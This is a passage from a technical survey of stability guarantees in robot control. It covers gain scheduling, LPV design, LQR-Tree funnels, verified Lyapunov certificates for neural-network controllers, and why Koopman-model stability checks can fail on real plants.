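The proof divides time into intervals of length T and treats A as constant within each. T must be long enough for the decay to offset the factor m, but short enough that A barely changes. The theorem's limit on L ensures that such a T exists. The condition does not depend on the total range of θ, so large changes are acceptable if they are slow. If m = 1, no frozen system amplifies its state, and A may change at any speed.

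For the leftover oscillation in the counterexample, λ is 0.1 and m is about 1.46. The theorem therefore allows θ to change by at most 0.009 per second, while cos 2t changes at up to 2 per second. At the allowed rate, θ would take more than three and a half minutes to go from −1 to 1. The theorem is conservative because it assumes that the phases of growth always line up in the worst way, which they may not.

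The values of m and λ also depend on how the programmer writes the controller. Two programs can store different internal variables but behave identically at every constant θ, so checks at constant θ cannot distinguish them. If the conversion between those variables depends on θ, the programs behave differently while θ is changing, and Shamma and Athans warn that one may be stable and the other unstable.

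Leith and Leithead found in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* that control papers often invoke slow-variation results to justify a design but rarely calculate the limit for the application in question, perhaps because the quantities it depends on are hard to evaluate. For nonlinear plants, the classical results also require the state to stay near the equilibria at which the designer linearised. A plant in transition between operating points need not be near any of them, as Middleton, Graebe and colleagues (2017) point out in *Design Methods*.

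### One Lyapunov function for every path

Linear parameter-varying design, or LPV design, deals with the movement of θ directly. It treats the plant as one system,

x' = A(θ(t))x + B(θ(t))u

and looks for a controller that is stable for every permitted path θ(t), including the fast ones. The proof again uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. If A(θ) now stands for the closed loop, V falls along every path when

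A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ) is negative definite for every θ in the range

Since P is the same for all θ, a change in θ cannot raise V. If A is a linear function of θ, checking the matrix inequality at both ends of the range is enough, because it then also holds in between.

For the leftover oscillation, the function V = e² + 0.2ee' + e'² falls at every stiffness between 0.81 and 1.19. The oscillation therefore dies out however θ moves, as long as θ stays within ±0.38. No single quadratic V can work for the full range of θ from −1 to 1, because it would also prove stability for θ = cos 2t, where the oscillation grows.

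A V that depends on θ can cover the full range if we limit the speed of θ. Let

V = (1.02 + 0.5θ)e² + 0.2ee' + e'²

Then, along the oscillation,

V' = −(0.2 + 0.1θ − 0.5θ')e² − 0.2e'²

The term in θ' appears because V depends on θ. The first bracket is smallest at θ = −1, where it is positive as long as θ rises by less than 0.2 per second. A rise from −1 to 1 must now take at least ten seconds, about a twentieth of the time the slow-variation theorem required for the same equation.

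These calculations take the old controller as given, whereas LPV design searches for the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Bernhardsson and Åström describe Apkarian and Gahinet's method, in which a single convex calculation produces the controller and checks stability for every path of θ within a bound. The condition it checks is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Shamma and Athans proposed another remedy in 1992, and *Gain Scheduling using Time-varying Kalman Filter for a class of LPV Systems*, by Cha, Rotkowitz and Anderson, describes and simplifies it. The controller computes the estimator's gain from the history of θ, instead of looking up the gain for the current θ as though θ had always had that value, so the estimator converges even when θ changes quickly. The LQR part still has to act much faster than θ changes, and the plant needs a stable inverse. Cha and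 colleagues replace most of the online computation with four stored designs, and in a simulation with θ = sin 3t the response is almost identical to that of the full method.

### What an LPV guarantee still assumes

The guarantee requires the parameter θ to stay within a stated range and, if V depends on θ, to change no faster than a stated rate. *Wind Turbine Control Systems* includes both bounds in its definition of an LPV system. The controller also needs an accurate measurement of θ. If the arm's scale takes a second to settle after the gripper closes, the controller uses gains for the wrong payload during that second, and a proof that assumes exact measurement does not cover it. The guarantee does not cover unmeasured changes, such as the ice on the wing.

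The model must also be correct, which is hard to ensure for a nonlinear plant. A common shortcut is to take the linearisations at the equilibria and treat them as one LPV system. Leith and Leithead's *Counter-Example to a Common LPV Gain-Scheduling Design Approach* tests this on a plant with a drag-like force −|x|x. The slope of that force is −2|x|, so the LPV model contains the term −2|x|x, which is twice the real drag. The error arises because the slope applies only to small deviations from an equilibrium, but the LPV model multiplies it by the whole state. The controller settled within two seconds on the LPV model, as required, but on the actual plant a step from −3.16 to 0 produced a response that appeared to be unstable.

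They then differentiated the plant's equations with respect to time. In the new equations, the slope −2|x| multiplies the rate of change of x. These equations are exact even far from an equilibrium. A controller designed for these equations was stable on the real plant and met the requirement.

In this example, θ is |x|, part of the plant's own state. The control signal and θ therefore affect each other, which creates a second feedback loop. MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* gives an example of this loop causing sustained oscillation, and suggests scheduling on the reference signal instead, because the plant cannot influence it. That removes the extra loop, but a robot that lags far behind its reference then uses gains meant for a state it has not reached. Shamma and Athans (1988) analysed scheduling on the reference and on the output in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear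 Gain Scheduled Control Systems*. Their guarantees require slow variation in both cases, and they state that stability is only local when scheduling on the reference.

### Funnels around planned movements

A robot making a large movement, such as swinging a pendulum up from hanging, spends most of the time far from any equilibrium. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) covers such movements with a collection of controllers, each with a verified set of states. The method builds the collection backwards from the goal.

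The algorithm starts with an ordinary LQR at the goal and uses the sums-of-squares test to find a region of attraction for it. It then picks a random state. If the state is already in a verified set, the algorithm discards it and picks another. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a feasible trajectory x₀(t) from that state to any point on the existing tree, which at first consists of the goal alone. If the optimiser fails, the algorithm drops the state for now, since a similar one may be easier to connect once the tree has grown.

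A planned trajectory on its own tolerates no error, so the next step is to stabilise it. The algorithm linearises the plant at every moment along x₀(t) and solves a time-varying version of the Riccati equation, working backwards from the end. This gives a feedback gain K(t) and a cost-to-go

V(x,t) = (x − x₀(t))ᵀ S(t) (x − x₀(t))

The controller's verified set at time t contains the states where V(x,t) ≤ ρ(t). As t advances, these ellipsoids trace out a tube around the trajectory, called a funnel. To show that no state escapes through the side, the algorithm checks that

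V' ≤ ρ' wherever V = ρ

A state at the edge then moves inwards at least as fast as the edge does. V may rise, as long as ρ rises at least as quickly. The last ellipsoid must fit inside the set already verified for the next controller. The algorithm adds the trajectory and its funnel to the tree as a new branch, picks another random state, and repeats.

In operation, the robot selects a funnel that contains its current state and runs that funnel's controller to the end of the trajectory. It then switches to the parent branch, one step nearer the goal, and continues until the LQR at the goal takes over. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of its funnel, it looks for another that contains its new state. If there is none, the robot has no guarantee of reaching the goal.

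### Why funnels can be joined

The first funnel's proof shows that every state inside it ends up in the second funnel, whose proof then applies. A chain of ten funnels needs only ten such proofs. Each proof covers the controller that is actually running, and it accounts for movement along the trajectory because V includes the time-varying S(t) and x₀(t). A gain schedule, by contrast, usually runs a blend of two designs, and their proofs at constant θ do not cover the blend while θ is changing.

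Even where their funnels overlap, a robot that kept switching between two controllers might never reach the end of either, since one controller can increase the other's V. Tedrake and colleagues mention that continuously searching for the best funnel during operation can cause chattering. Their robot therefore stays on its current branch until the branch ends, unless a disturbance pushes it out of the funnel. Without disturbances, it makes a finite number of switches, each towards the goal.

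As with a single region of attraction, the algorithm must verify every funnel again if the payload gets heavier. The certificates also apply to a Taylor model of the plant, and Tedrake and colleagues note that the resulting error can be bounded but do not bound it.

### The cost of covering the state space

A simulated pendulum with limited torque needed 13 branches, after which 1,000 random states in a row fell inside the verified set. This is good evidence of coverage, although it does not rule out a gap of a few tenths of a percent. Tedrake and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the funnels fill the set of states from which the robot can reach the goal, with probability one. The proof requires controllable linearisations and a planner with some chance of connecting every such state to the tree. It does not establish how many branches a given robot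 needs, and the funnels shrink towards the edge of the reachable set.

The pendulum has only two state variables. If each funnel runs the full length of the region but is only a fifth as wide as the region in every other direction, five funnels side by side would roughly cover a two-dimensional region. A quadrotor's usual model has 12 state variables, so the same arrangement would take 5¹¹ funnels, or nearly 49 million. Even this count is too low, because it treats the funnels as boxes, and in 11 dimensions a ball fills less than 0.1% of the box around it. The grid in a gain schedule also grows exponentially, but with the number of scheduling variables, and an aircraft may need only two or three of these however many state variables it has.

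Motor limits also make verification harder. Each motor can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, and the verification has to treat every combination separately. With m motors there are 3ᵐ cases, or 2,187 for an arm with seven joints and over half a million for a four-legged robot with twelve.

Tedrake and colleagues acknowledge that covering the whole reachable set may be impractical in higher dimensions, and perhaps unnecessary. They suggest sampling more often from the starting states that matter and stopping once the tree covers those.

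## Certificates for neural-network controllers

Tedrake and colleagues verified their funnels with sums-of-squares optimisation, which works on polynomials. A neural network is not a polynomial, because it passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). To certify such a controller, researchers usually train a second network as its Lyapunov function V, then use a solver to check the two networks together. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof concerns only the final weights.

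### Conditions on the two networks

For the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), V must again be zero at the operating point x = 0 and positive elsewhere in the region, and V' = ∇V·f(x, π(x)) must be negative everywhere except at x = 0. If the controller acts in discrete time steps, the last condition is instead that V decreases at each step.

A suitable network design satisfies the first two conditions. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) uses V = (φᵀx)² + ε‖x‖², where the vector φ is a network's output and ε is a small positive constant. This V is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, whatever the network's weights.

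The controller needs similar care. If u* is the command that holds the robot at its operating point and c is the actuator limit, then

u = c·tanh(N(x) − N(0) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c))

never exceeds the limit and equals u* at x = 0 for any network N. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use this form. They report that two earlier methods handled this condition incorrectly, so the supposed operating point was not an equilibrium and the guarantee of convergence was unsound.

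### Training on violations

Only the third condition is left for training. A typical loss is the average, over sampled states, of

max(0, V'(x) + k‖x‖²)

so a state adds to the loss only if V fails to fall there by a margin that k sets. Gradient descent then adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

Random sampling soon stops finding violations, so the algorithm searches for them directly. It starts from random states and moves each one along the gradient to increase V' + k‖x‖², returning it to the training region if it strays outside. The algorithm adds any violating states, called counterexamples, to the training set and retrains the networks, repeating the cycle until the search finds none. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) add a second search that needs no gradients, since gradients almost vanish where tanh is saturated. They also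 start 30% of their searches near the operating point, where verification often fails.

This loop is good at repairing a controller that nearly works but poor at finding one from random weights. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then fit V to that controller, and finally train the two together.

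Li, Zhong and colleagues begin instead with an estimate of the region of attraction. They use a function from a theorem by Zubov:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs along the whole trajectory from x. W is zero at the operating point, rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, and equals 1 outside it. If V approximates W, its values indicate roughly where the edge is while training is still under way. The algorithm can then draw some training states from inside the current estimate and others from where V is close to 1. States from outside alone could make the estimate collapse, and states from inside alone would give it no reason to grow. Uniform sampling would supply almost nothing but outside states, because the final region for a cart-pole (a pendulum on a moving cart) filled less than 1% of the training box.

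Integrating along every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so the algorithm simulates only a short stretch, as little as 0.01 seconds, and estimates the rest of the integral from the current V. It also enlarges the training box as it finds converging trajectories that travel further out. A second stage then refines the result with a counterexample loop. When Li, Zhong and colleagues left out the first stage, or replaced its sampling with random draws, every run on the cart-pole and on a planar quadrotor failed, even when they checked only simulated trajectories.

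### Why a low loss is not a proof

A loss of zero means V falls at every sampled state, but V may still rise between samples. Suppose its rate of change, V', is −0.01 at a sample and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. V' is then guaranteed to be negative only within 0.001 of that sample. Covering a box two units wide therefore takes 1,000 samples along each axis, which is a million samples for two state variables and 10¹⁸ for six.

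The targeted search is much more efficient, but it can get stuck at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Simulated trajectories are an even weaker check on the candidate certificate V. When Li, Zhong and colleagues stopped after the first stage, the cart-pole controller passed their trajectory test in every run, but V failed the counterexample search in every run. The controller may have worked from all the states tested, but V was not a valid certificate for it.

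### Checking every state

A solver can cover all the states between samples by calculating bounds that hold throughout a box of states. For the earlier system x' = −x + x³ with V = x², V' = −2x² + 2x⁴. When x is between 0.5 and 0.6, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second at most 0.26, so V' is negative throughout the interval. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the same calculation gives an upper bound of +0.81. This bound is too loose to show whether V rises, because it adds maxima that the two terms reach at different values of x. The solver therefore splits the interval and recalculates, and after a few splits it has four pieces, each with a negative upper bound.

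The logical solver dReal searches for a state that violates the certificate's conditions by splitting the state space into boxes and checking each with interval bounds. If it rules out every box, no such state exists. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also split boxes, but they pass linear upper and lower bounds through the network instead of plain intervals. These bounds are usually tighter, so fewer splits are needed. On six two-variable problems, Li, Zhong and colleagues measured running times of three to four seconds with α,β-CROWN and between two minutes and eleven hours with dReal.

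Ledesma Martin and Pauli use mixed-integer optimisation. A ReLU is either on or off, so a binary variable can represent it exactly. In each cell of the state space, the optimiser looks for the largest possible change in V over one time step, with linear bounds in place of the nonlinear dynamics. If even this overestimate is negative, V falls throughout the cell.

With ReLU units, V consists of flat pieces, and its gradient is constant on each piece. The verifier *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel, so on each one the solver has to bound only f, not the product of f with a varying gradient. The number of pieces can be large, and was 10,868 for one system with three state variables.

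All these methods have trouble at the operating point, where V' is zero. In the example, the upper bound on V' for x between 0 and 0.1 is 0.0002, and however often the solver splits this interval, the piece containing x = 0 never gets a negative bound. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the operating point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that, because of this omission, they have not established convergence to the operating point. Li, Zhong and colleagues leave out a small level set of V and prove that trajectories enter it and stay there.

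Hu and colleagues deal with the excluded ball around the equilibrium by using the proof of Lyapunov's indirect method, which gives a radius within which the linearisation's remainder is small enough for a quadratic V to decrease. If the excluded ball is small enough compared with that radius, every trajectory that enters it converges to the equilibrium. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the excluded radius was 0.04 in normalised units and the largest permissible radius was 0.062. However, they estimate the size of the remainder from densely sampled states, so this part of the argument is not strictly a proof.

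### The box and the region of attraction

Solvers usually check a box because boxes are easy to split. A trajectory can leave the box even while the Lyapunov function V is falling, so the guarantee covers only a level set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that fits inside. In discrete time, a robot might jump over the boundary of the level set in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore take the lowest value of V on a ring around the box, wide enough to contain every state outside the box that the robot can reach from it in one step, and set c just below that value.

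Much of the box can be lost this way. In the pendulum experiment, the verified box had an area of 576, in units that mix radians with radians per second. The best type of network gave certified level sets with an average area of 132, or 23% of the box. A plain quadratic V gave 60, or about 10%.

That network, called a PLNet, keeps V between two quadratic functions, ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². The closer μ and ν are, the rounder the level sets, and a round set can fill more of a square box than a long thin one. After training, Ledesma Martin and Pauli also enlarge the box ring by ring until verification fails, without changing the networks. With μ = 0.5, the final area was 1,511 for ν = 1 and 232 for ν = 16, based on one run for each value of ν.

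These areas are less impressive than they look, because the pendulum is easy to control. Its motor can deliver 6 N·m, while gravity's torque never exceeds 0.74 N·m, so the motor can lift the arm from any angle. The DFKI arm was harder to control because its controller could use at most half of gravity's peak torque. On a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic V achieved an area of 55.8, against an average of 24.2 for the PLNet, in less than half the time. A neural V can represent more shapes than a quadratic one, but training doesn't always find a better shape.

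### How many state variables

Larger problems soon exhaust the solvers, as the times below show.

| System | State variables | What the solver proved | Computing time | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Trajectories from a level set reach a small set around upright | 3.6 seconds | Li, Zhong and colleagues |
| Cart-pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours | Li, Zhong and colleagues |
| Two-link arm | 4 | V falls throughout a box, outside a tiny hole | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
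| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories cannot leave one level set | 58 hours | Li, Zhong and colleagues |
| Epidemic model without a controller | 10 | V falls throughout a box, outside a tiny hole | 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues certified controllers for two systems with three state variables, including the levitated ball. They learned the coefficients of the equations using 50 to 300 measurements, but assumed they already knew which terms could appear. The box for the levitated ball allows its air gap to vary by only 1.5 mm either side of 7 mm.

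The ten-variable epidemic model took far less time than the four-variable arm, so the time depends on more than the number of variables. The epidemic equations contain only products of two variables, and the model has no neural controller. The arm's equations contain sines, cosines and a matrix inverse, and its controller has four layers of 64 units. The arm's box covers joint angles of up to 22.5° in either direction. An arm moving outwards at that limit leaves the box, so the region from which it is sure to converge is again smaller than the box. The epidemic model's variables are infected fractions, which its equations keep between 0 and 1.

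For neural controllers, these proofs of convergence cover systems with up to four state variables. For a quadrotor with six, Li, Zhong and colleagues proved only that it stays within a level set, by checking a very thin band around the set's edge. They checked convergence only with the counterexample search. For a full quadrotor model, which has twelve variables (a seven-joint arm has 14), the search kept finding violations after long training, and they relied on simulated trajectories.

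Li, Zhong and colleagues obtained a region with 330 times the volume of the best earlier method's for the cart-pole, and about 150,000 times for the planar quadrotor. The quadrotor's state has six dimensions, so a region seven times as wide in every direction would have more than 100,000 times the volume. The cart-pole region is formally verified, but the quadrotor region is not.

A better verifier will probably extend these limits but not remove them. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

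### Keeping a local guarantee while learning

Even if nobody can verify the whole controller, it may still be possible to preserve a linear controller's guarantee near the operating point. Starting training from an LQR controller is not enough to do this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli start this way, as do Niloy and colleagues, but later training can change the gains, so the proof for the original gains no longer applies.

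The LEOC method blends a linear controller with a learned one, and moves towards the linear controller as the robot nears the operating point. A simple controller of this type is

u = −(1 − w(x))Kx + w(x)N(x)

where the weight w is zero at x = 0 and grows with distance. If w grows with the square of the distance, the learned term has no first-order effect. The matrix A of the linearisation is then the same as with the linear controller alone, so the operating point remains stable whatever the network learns.

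But the stable region may shrink. Consider the earlier 1 kg pendulum with a stiffness of 15 N·m/rad, which recovers from rest at tilts of up to 30.6°. Suppose the network has wrongly learned to push the arm over with 5 N·m, and its weight is w = 10θ². At 4.8°, that weight is only 7%, but it is enough to cancel the remaining restoring torque. From any larger tilt on that side, the arm falls. The local theorem still holds, but over a much smaller region.

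A stricter construction keeps w at zero throughout a level set where the linear controller is already certified. A trajectory that starts in this set never leaves it, so the network cannot affect it and the certificate still holds throughout the set. Learning can still improve on the local stabiliser outside the set, for example by bringing the robot into it from further away, but states outside the set have no guarantee until someone verifies the network there.

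### Networks that depend on a parameter

Each certificate so far in this section holds for one fixed operating condition. Niloy and colleagues instead train a controller π(x, θ) and a Lyapunov function V(x, θ) that both take a measured parameter θ as an input, as a gain schedule does. Their method, Neural-NPV, applies directly to nonlinear plants, without the linear approximation used in LPV design.

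Like LPV design, it assumes bounds on the range and rate of θ. For every θ in the range and every x in the region, V must lie between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and satisfy

V' = ∂V/∂x·f + ∂V/∂θ·θ' ≤ −k‖x‖²

Since θ' enters linearly, only its extreme values need to be checked. The robust region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the robot converges for every permitted path of θ. Niloy and colleagues estimate it as the set of states where V(x, θ) ≤ 1 for every θ, and train the networks to make this set as large as possible without violations.

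They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor effectiveness θ varies between 0.2 and 1. The estimated region covered every tilt and was markedly larger than the region from a sums-of-squares method. They also trained a six-variable quadrotor model under wind forces of up to 2 N along each axis. In both cases, a million simulated trajectories starting in the estimated region all converged.

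However, neither region is formally certified. The counterexample search still found violations at about 1% of a million deliberately difficult states, and Niloy and colleagues describe their evaluation as empirical. They explain that current verifiers do not directly support a level set that involves a maximum over θ. They also check V only at states where V ≤ 1 for every θ. A trajectory could leave this set as θ changes, even while V falls at the current θ, so a full proof would have to check every pair (x, θ) with V(x, θ) ≤ 1.

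If θ leaves its range, the conditions no longer guarantee that V falls. In the pendulum, gravity's torque peaks at 0.49 N·m and the motor can deliver at most 3θ N·m. At θ = 0.2 that is 0.6 N·m, enough to hold the arm at any tilt. At θ = 0.15 it is 0.45 N·m, so an arm released from rest at 70° falls at first, whatever the controller commands. In the quadrotor test, the wind force changed up to seven times faster than the training had allowed for, but this breach of the rate limit did no harm.

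A wrong measurement of θ can be as serious as a θ outside the range. The conditions apply to π(x, θ) with the true θ, but the robot runs π(x, θ̂) with the measured value θ̂. Suppose the controller near upright is an LQR gain schedule with the lowest possible stiffness, which is twice what gravity requires. If the sensor reads full effectiveness when the true value is 0.4, the arm gets only 80% of the stiffness it needs and upright becomes unstable, even though both values are within the permitted range. Niloy and colleagues assume that θ is known exactly, and note that for wind the robot would need an estimator in practice.

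### Exact and statistical certification

When an exact proof is infeasible, simulated trajectories can still support a weaker statement. If a fraction p of the starting states fail, the probability that N independent random draws all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). After a million successes, we can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than seven starting states in a million fail. This formula does not depend on the number of variables, so it applies equally to the twelve-variable quadrotor, for which Li, Zhong and colleagues simulated over a million trajectories without a failure.

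SCORE certifies regions of attraction statistically. An exact certificate covers every state in its level set, so one failing state would disprove it, whereas a statistical certificate allows a small set of failing states. A statistical certificate also applies only to the conditions that varied between samples. Niloy and colleagues used one path of θ for each system, so their million successes are little evidence about the other paths that the robust region of attraction is meant to cover.

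## When a proof about the model fails on the robot

A certificate is a proof about equations, and for a robot with a learned model those equations come from data. The usual argument from the proof to the machine has three lines:

1. The controller stabilises the model.
2. The model predicts the robot well.
3. Therefore the controller stabilises the robot.

A proof can settle the first line. The evidence for the claim about prediction is normally an average error on recorded data, and no average error, however small, is enough to support the conclusion.

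### What an average leaves out

An average gives little weight to rare states, but a controller may steer the robot into them. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that a reinforcement-learning agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already named the underlying problem, which is that training minimises prediction error while the user wants a controller that works. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), this mismatch is often acceptable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

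An average also ignores the slope of the error. By Lyapunov's indirect method, stability at an operating point depends on derivatives, and an error can be tiny and steep at once. Suppose the plant is

x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t + 0.001 sin(1000x_t)

and the model omits the sine, so its prediction is never off by more than 0.001. A linear system in discrete time is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. With u = −0.7x, the model multiplies the state by 0.4 at each step and is clearly stable. The sine has a slope of 1 at zero, however, so the plant multiplies a small deviation by 1.4, and zero is unstable. The damage here is slight, because the state drifts away and settles 0.0017 from the target. Other learned models fail much worse.

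### A linear model in more coordinates

Koopman models are popular with roboticists because they make nonlinear robots look linear. The idea, which dates from 1931, is to follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. With the input fixed, the operation that advances all such functions by one step is linear, even for a nonlinear robot, but there are infinitely many functions to follow. In practice, an encoder Φ, usually a neural network, calculates a finite number of them. The lifted or latent state z = Φ(x) contains x and the extra features, and training looks for matrices A and B such that

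z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t + Bu_t

LQR then supplies a feedback u = −Kz. The standard check is that the latent matrix A − BK is stable.

Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, show why this check can mislead. In the latent loop, the model starts each step from its own last prediction. The robot instead measures x, encodes it, applies u = −KΦ(x), and lets physics produce the next x, which it then encodes afresh. If J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at the target, and A_f and B_f are the plant's true linearisation, a small deviation on the robot evolves according to

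F = A_f − B_f K J

For a robot with four state variables and 60 extra features, F is a 4 × 4 matrix and A − BK is 64 × 64. A − BK can be stable even when F is not.

The smallest example has one state variable, x_{t+1} = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u, and the encoder adds one feature, x². The model predicts the next x exactly. It predicts the next x² as −0.1x + 0.9x² − 0.75u, which is wrong near zero because the true value has no linear terms in x or u. LQR assigns gains of 0.022 to x and −0.863 to x². The closed-loop latent matrix then has eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.38, both below 1, so the controller passes the stability check on the model. On the plant, x² has zero slope at x = 0, so only the gain on x affects the linearised dynamics. This gives F = 1.1 − 0.022 = 1.078, which is above 1, so the plant is unstable at zero.

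The model's stability comes from predicting a value that x² cannot have. Starting from x = 0.01, the model predicts that x² will be about −0.0008 after one step, and in the latent loop this negative value produces a strong correction at the next step. On the robot, the encoder calculates x² from the new measurement and gets a small positive number, so the correction does not occur. After 30 steps the model predicts x = 0.0027, while the plant has reached 1.29.

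### Matching first derivatives

The repair is a stricter condition on the model. Let f be the plant's true one-step map, and let

E(x, u) = Φ(f(x, u)) − AΦ(x) − Bu

be the error in predicting the whole latent state. Abuduweili and Liu call the model tangent-invariant if the first derivatives of E vanish at the target, which means that

AJ = JA_f and B = JB_f

Every eigenvalue of F is then also an eigenvalue of the latent matrix A − BK. If Fv = λv, the matching equations give (A − BK)Jv = JFv = λJv, and Jv is not zero because z contains x. So if the latent matrix is stable, F is too, and the target is locally stable on the robot. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is differentiable at the target and that the actuators do not saturate nearby.

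An approximate match can be enough. The robot is still locally stable if the norm of the mismatch, JF − (A − BK)J, is smaller than the stability radius of A − BK. That radius is the size of the smallest change to the matrix that would put one of its eigenvalues on the unit circle. This condition is sufficient but may be very conservative.

The same argument applies to the plant without feedback. An upright pendulum has an eigenvalue above 1, so the A in a tangent-invariant model of it must have that eigenvalue too. Some Koopman methods force A to be stable, which is sensible for a plant that is stable on its own, but such a model cannot match the plant's first derivatives at an unstable target.

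### Forty controllers against forty

Abduweili and Liu tested this on four simulated systems that fall over without feedback: a cart-pole in two simulators, a cart with a double pole, and an upright double pendulum. They trained ten models with each method on each system. Their method, Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK), first estimates A_f and B_f by least squares from recorded transitions near the target. It then builds A and B from these estimates so that the matching equations hold at every training update, and trains the rest of the model to predict.

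All 40 standard Koopman controllers passed the latent check but were unstable on the simulated plant. All 40 TIK controllers stabilised it. In one run with the double pole, the standard model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6°, but the poles fell. The table gives the number of controllers that were locally stable on the plant.

| Method | Cart-pole, two simulators | Double cart-pole | Double pendulum |
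|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Koopman with a penalty on latent prediction error | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Two Koopman methods with a stable A | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Neural model, linearised at each step | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TIK | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Prediction error could not have told you which controllers were stable. On one cart-pole, the error over 14 steps was 0.013 for the standard models and 0.012 for those trained with the penalty. The mismatch in first derivatives differed far more, with a median of 134 for the standard models and 0.21 for the penalised ones. Even 0.21 is well above the stability radius, which cannot exceed about 0.016 when the latent matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.984. The penalised controllers were stable anyway, so missing the theorem's margin is weak evidence of instability.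 The neural models predicted the double cart-pole and double pendulum better than the Koopman models did, yet only one of the 20 controllers that used the neural models was stable.

An earlier method by Shi and Meng produced 29 stable controllers out of 40 in the same test, so the 40 failures out of 40 are not a general failure rate for Koopman control. When Abuduweili and Liu removed one term from the standard training loss, the number of unstable controllers fell from 40 to 28. But changing the LQR weights barely helped, and 39 of the 40 standard controllers remained unstable at every weight tried.

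A safety supervisor that relies on the same model has the same problem. On one cart-pole, a filter that used the latent model to predict violations still let the standard controller break its limits in 41% of episodes. With the locally fitted linear model, the same filter prevented every violation. The filter did much worse on a separate cart-pole benchmark, where 72% of episodes included a violation with the linear model and 86% with the latent one.

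### What the repair leaves local

TIK's gain at the target equals the LQR gain for the fitted linearisation, so the neural encoder adds nothing to ordinary linearisation from data near the target. Abuduweili and Liu say that any advantage must come from further away. In one test on the double cart-pole, TIK succeeded in 83% of runs and fitted LQR in 90%. In swinging up a single pole within force and track limits, TIK succeeded in every run with 2 milliseconds of planning per step, compared with 50% for a planner using the fitted linear model. That comparison favours TIK somewhat, because TIK was the only method whose planner settings Abuduweili and Liu tuned for the task.

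The theorem also gives no radius for the region from which the controller can recover. On the double cart-pole, the median TIK controller initially recovered from tilts of up to 0.06 rad, or 3.4°. Further training on its own runs raised this to 0.15 rad, the same as LQR with the simulator's exact derivatives. To certify a region, Abuduweili and Liu need bounds on the plant's curvature and on the error of the linear fit. With these bounds, they can calculate an ellipsoid that the state, once inside, will still be in at every later sampling instant. The proof does not cover what happens between samples or before the state enters the ellipsoid.

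A single linear latent model can satisfy the matching equations at two controllable equilibria only if the plant has the same linearisation at both. A pendulum has different linearisations when hanging and upright, so no such model can match it at both positions. Adding terms that multiply the input by the latent state removes this restriction, although a match at every target may still not exist.

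The theorem needs A_f and B_f, which nobody knows exactly for a real robot. Abuduweili and Liu therefore propose an offline test that uses the curvature and measurement noise to bound the error of the fitted closed loop, then compares the bound with that loop's stability radius. All 20 TIK controllers passed under six combinations of system and data. On the double cart-pole with the highest noise level, none passed, although all 20 were stable. That noise level was only 10⁻⁶, whereas a joint sensor with a million steps per turn has a resolution of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ rad. Passing did not formally prove stability either, because the curvature bounds were estimates. In one set of 100 cart-pole fits, 20 of these estimates were too low. All the results came from simulation, and the effects of hardware noise and contact remain to be studied.

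### Bounding the error at every state

Another way to strengthen the claim about prediction is to replace the average with a worst case. Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, do this for a module that one robot has learned and another reuses to follow trajectories. They bound the second robot's tracking error by the worst mismatch between the two robots at any frequency, provided that both are stable and linear under their existing controllers. The bound depends on which robot learned the module. For robots with time constants of 1 and 2 seconds, it is 100% of the trajectory's size when the faster robot reuses the slower one's module, and 50% when the slower robot reuses the faster one's.

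In *ADAPT*, Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017) apply a worst-case bound to policies trained in a simulator. At the start of a run, their algorithm simulates the learned policy to obtain a reference trajectory. A second controller then keeps the robot near that trajectory by model predictive control, solving a short planning problem at every step and applying only the first command. They assume that the robot's next state differs from the simulator's by a disturbance from a bounded set W, and the planner's simplified model differs from the simulator by an error from a bounded set D.

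If the simulator's dynamics are smooth and the tracking controller does not saturate, the robot stays inside a tube around the reference. Like the plant with the sine term, it may never converge, but it stays close. If the reward also changes gradually with state and action, the loss of reward compared with the simulator is at most

c·T·√‖W + D‖

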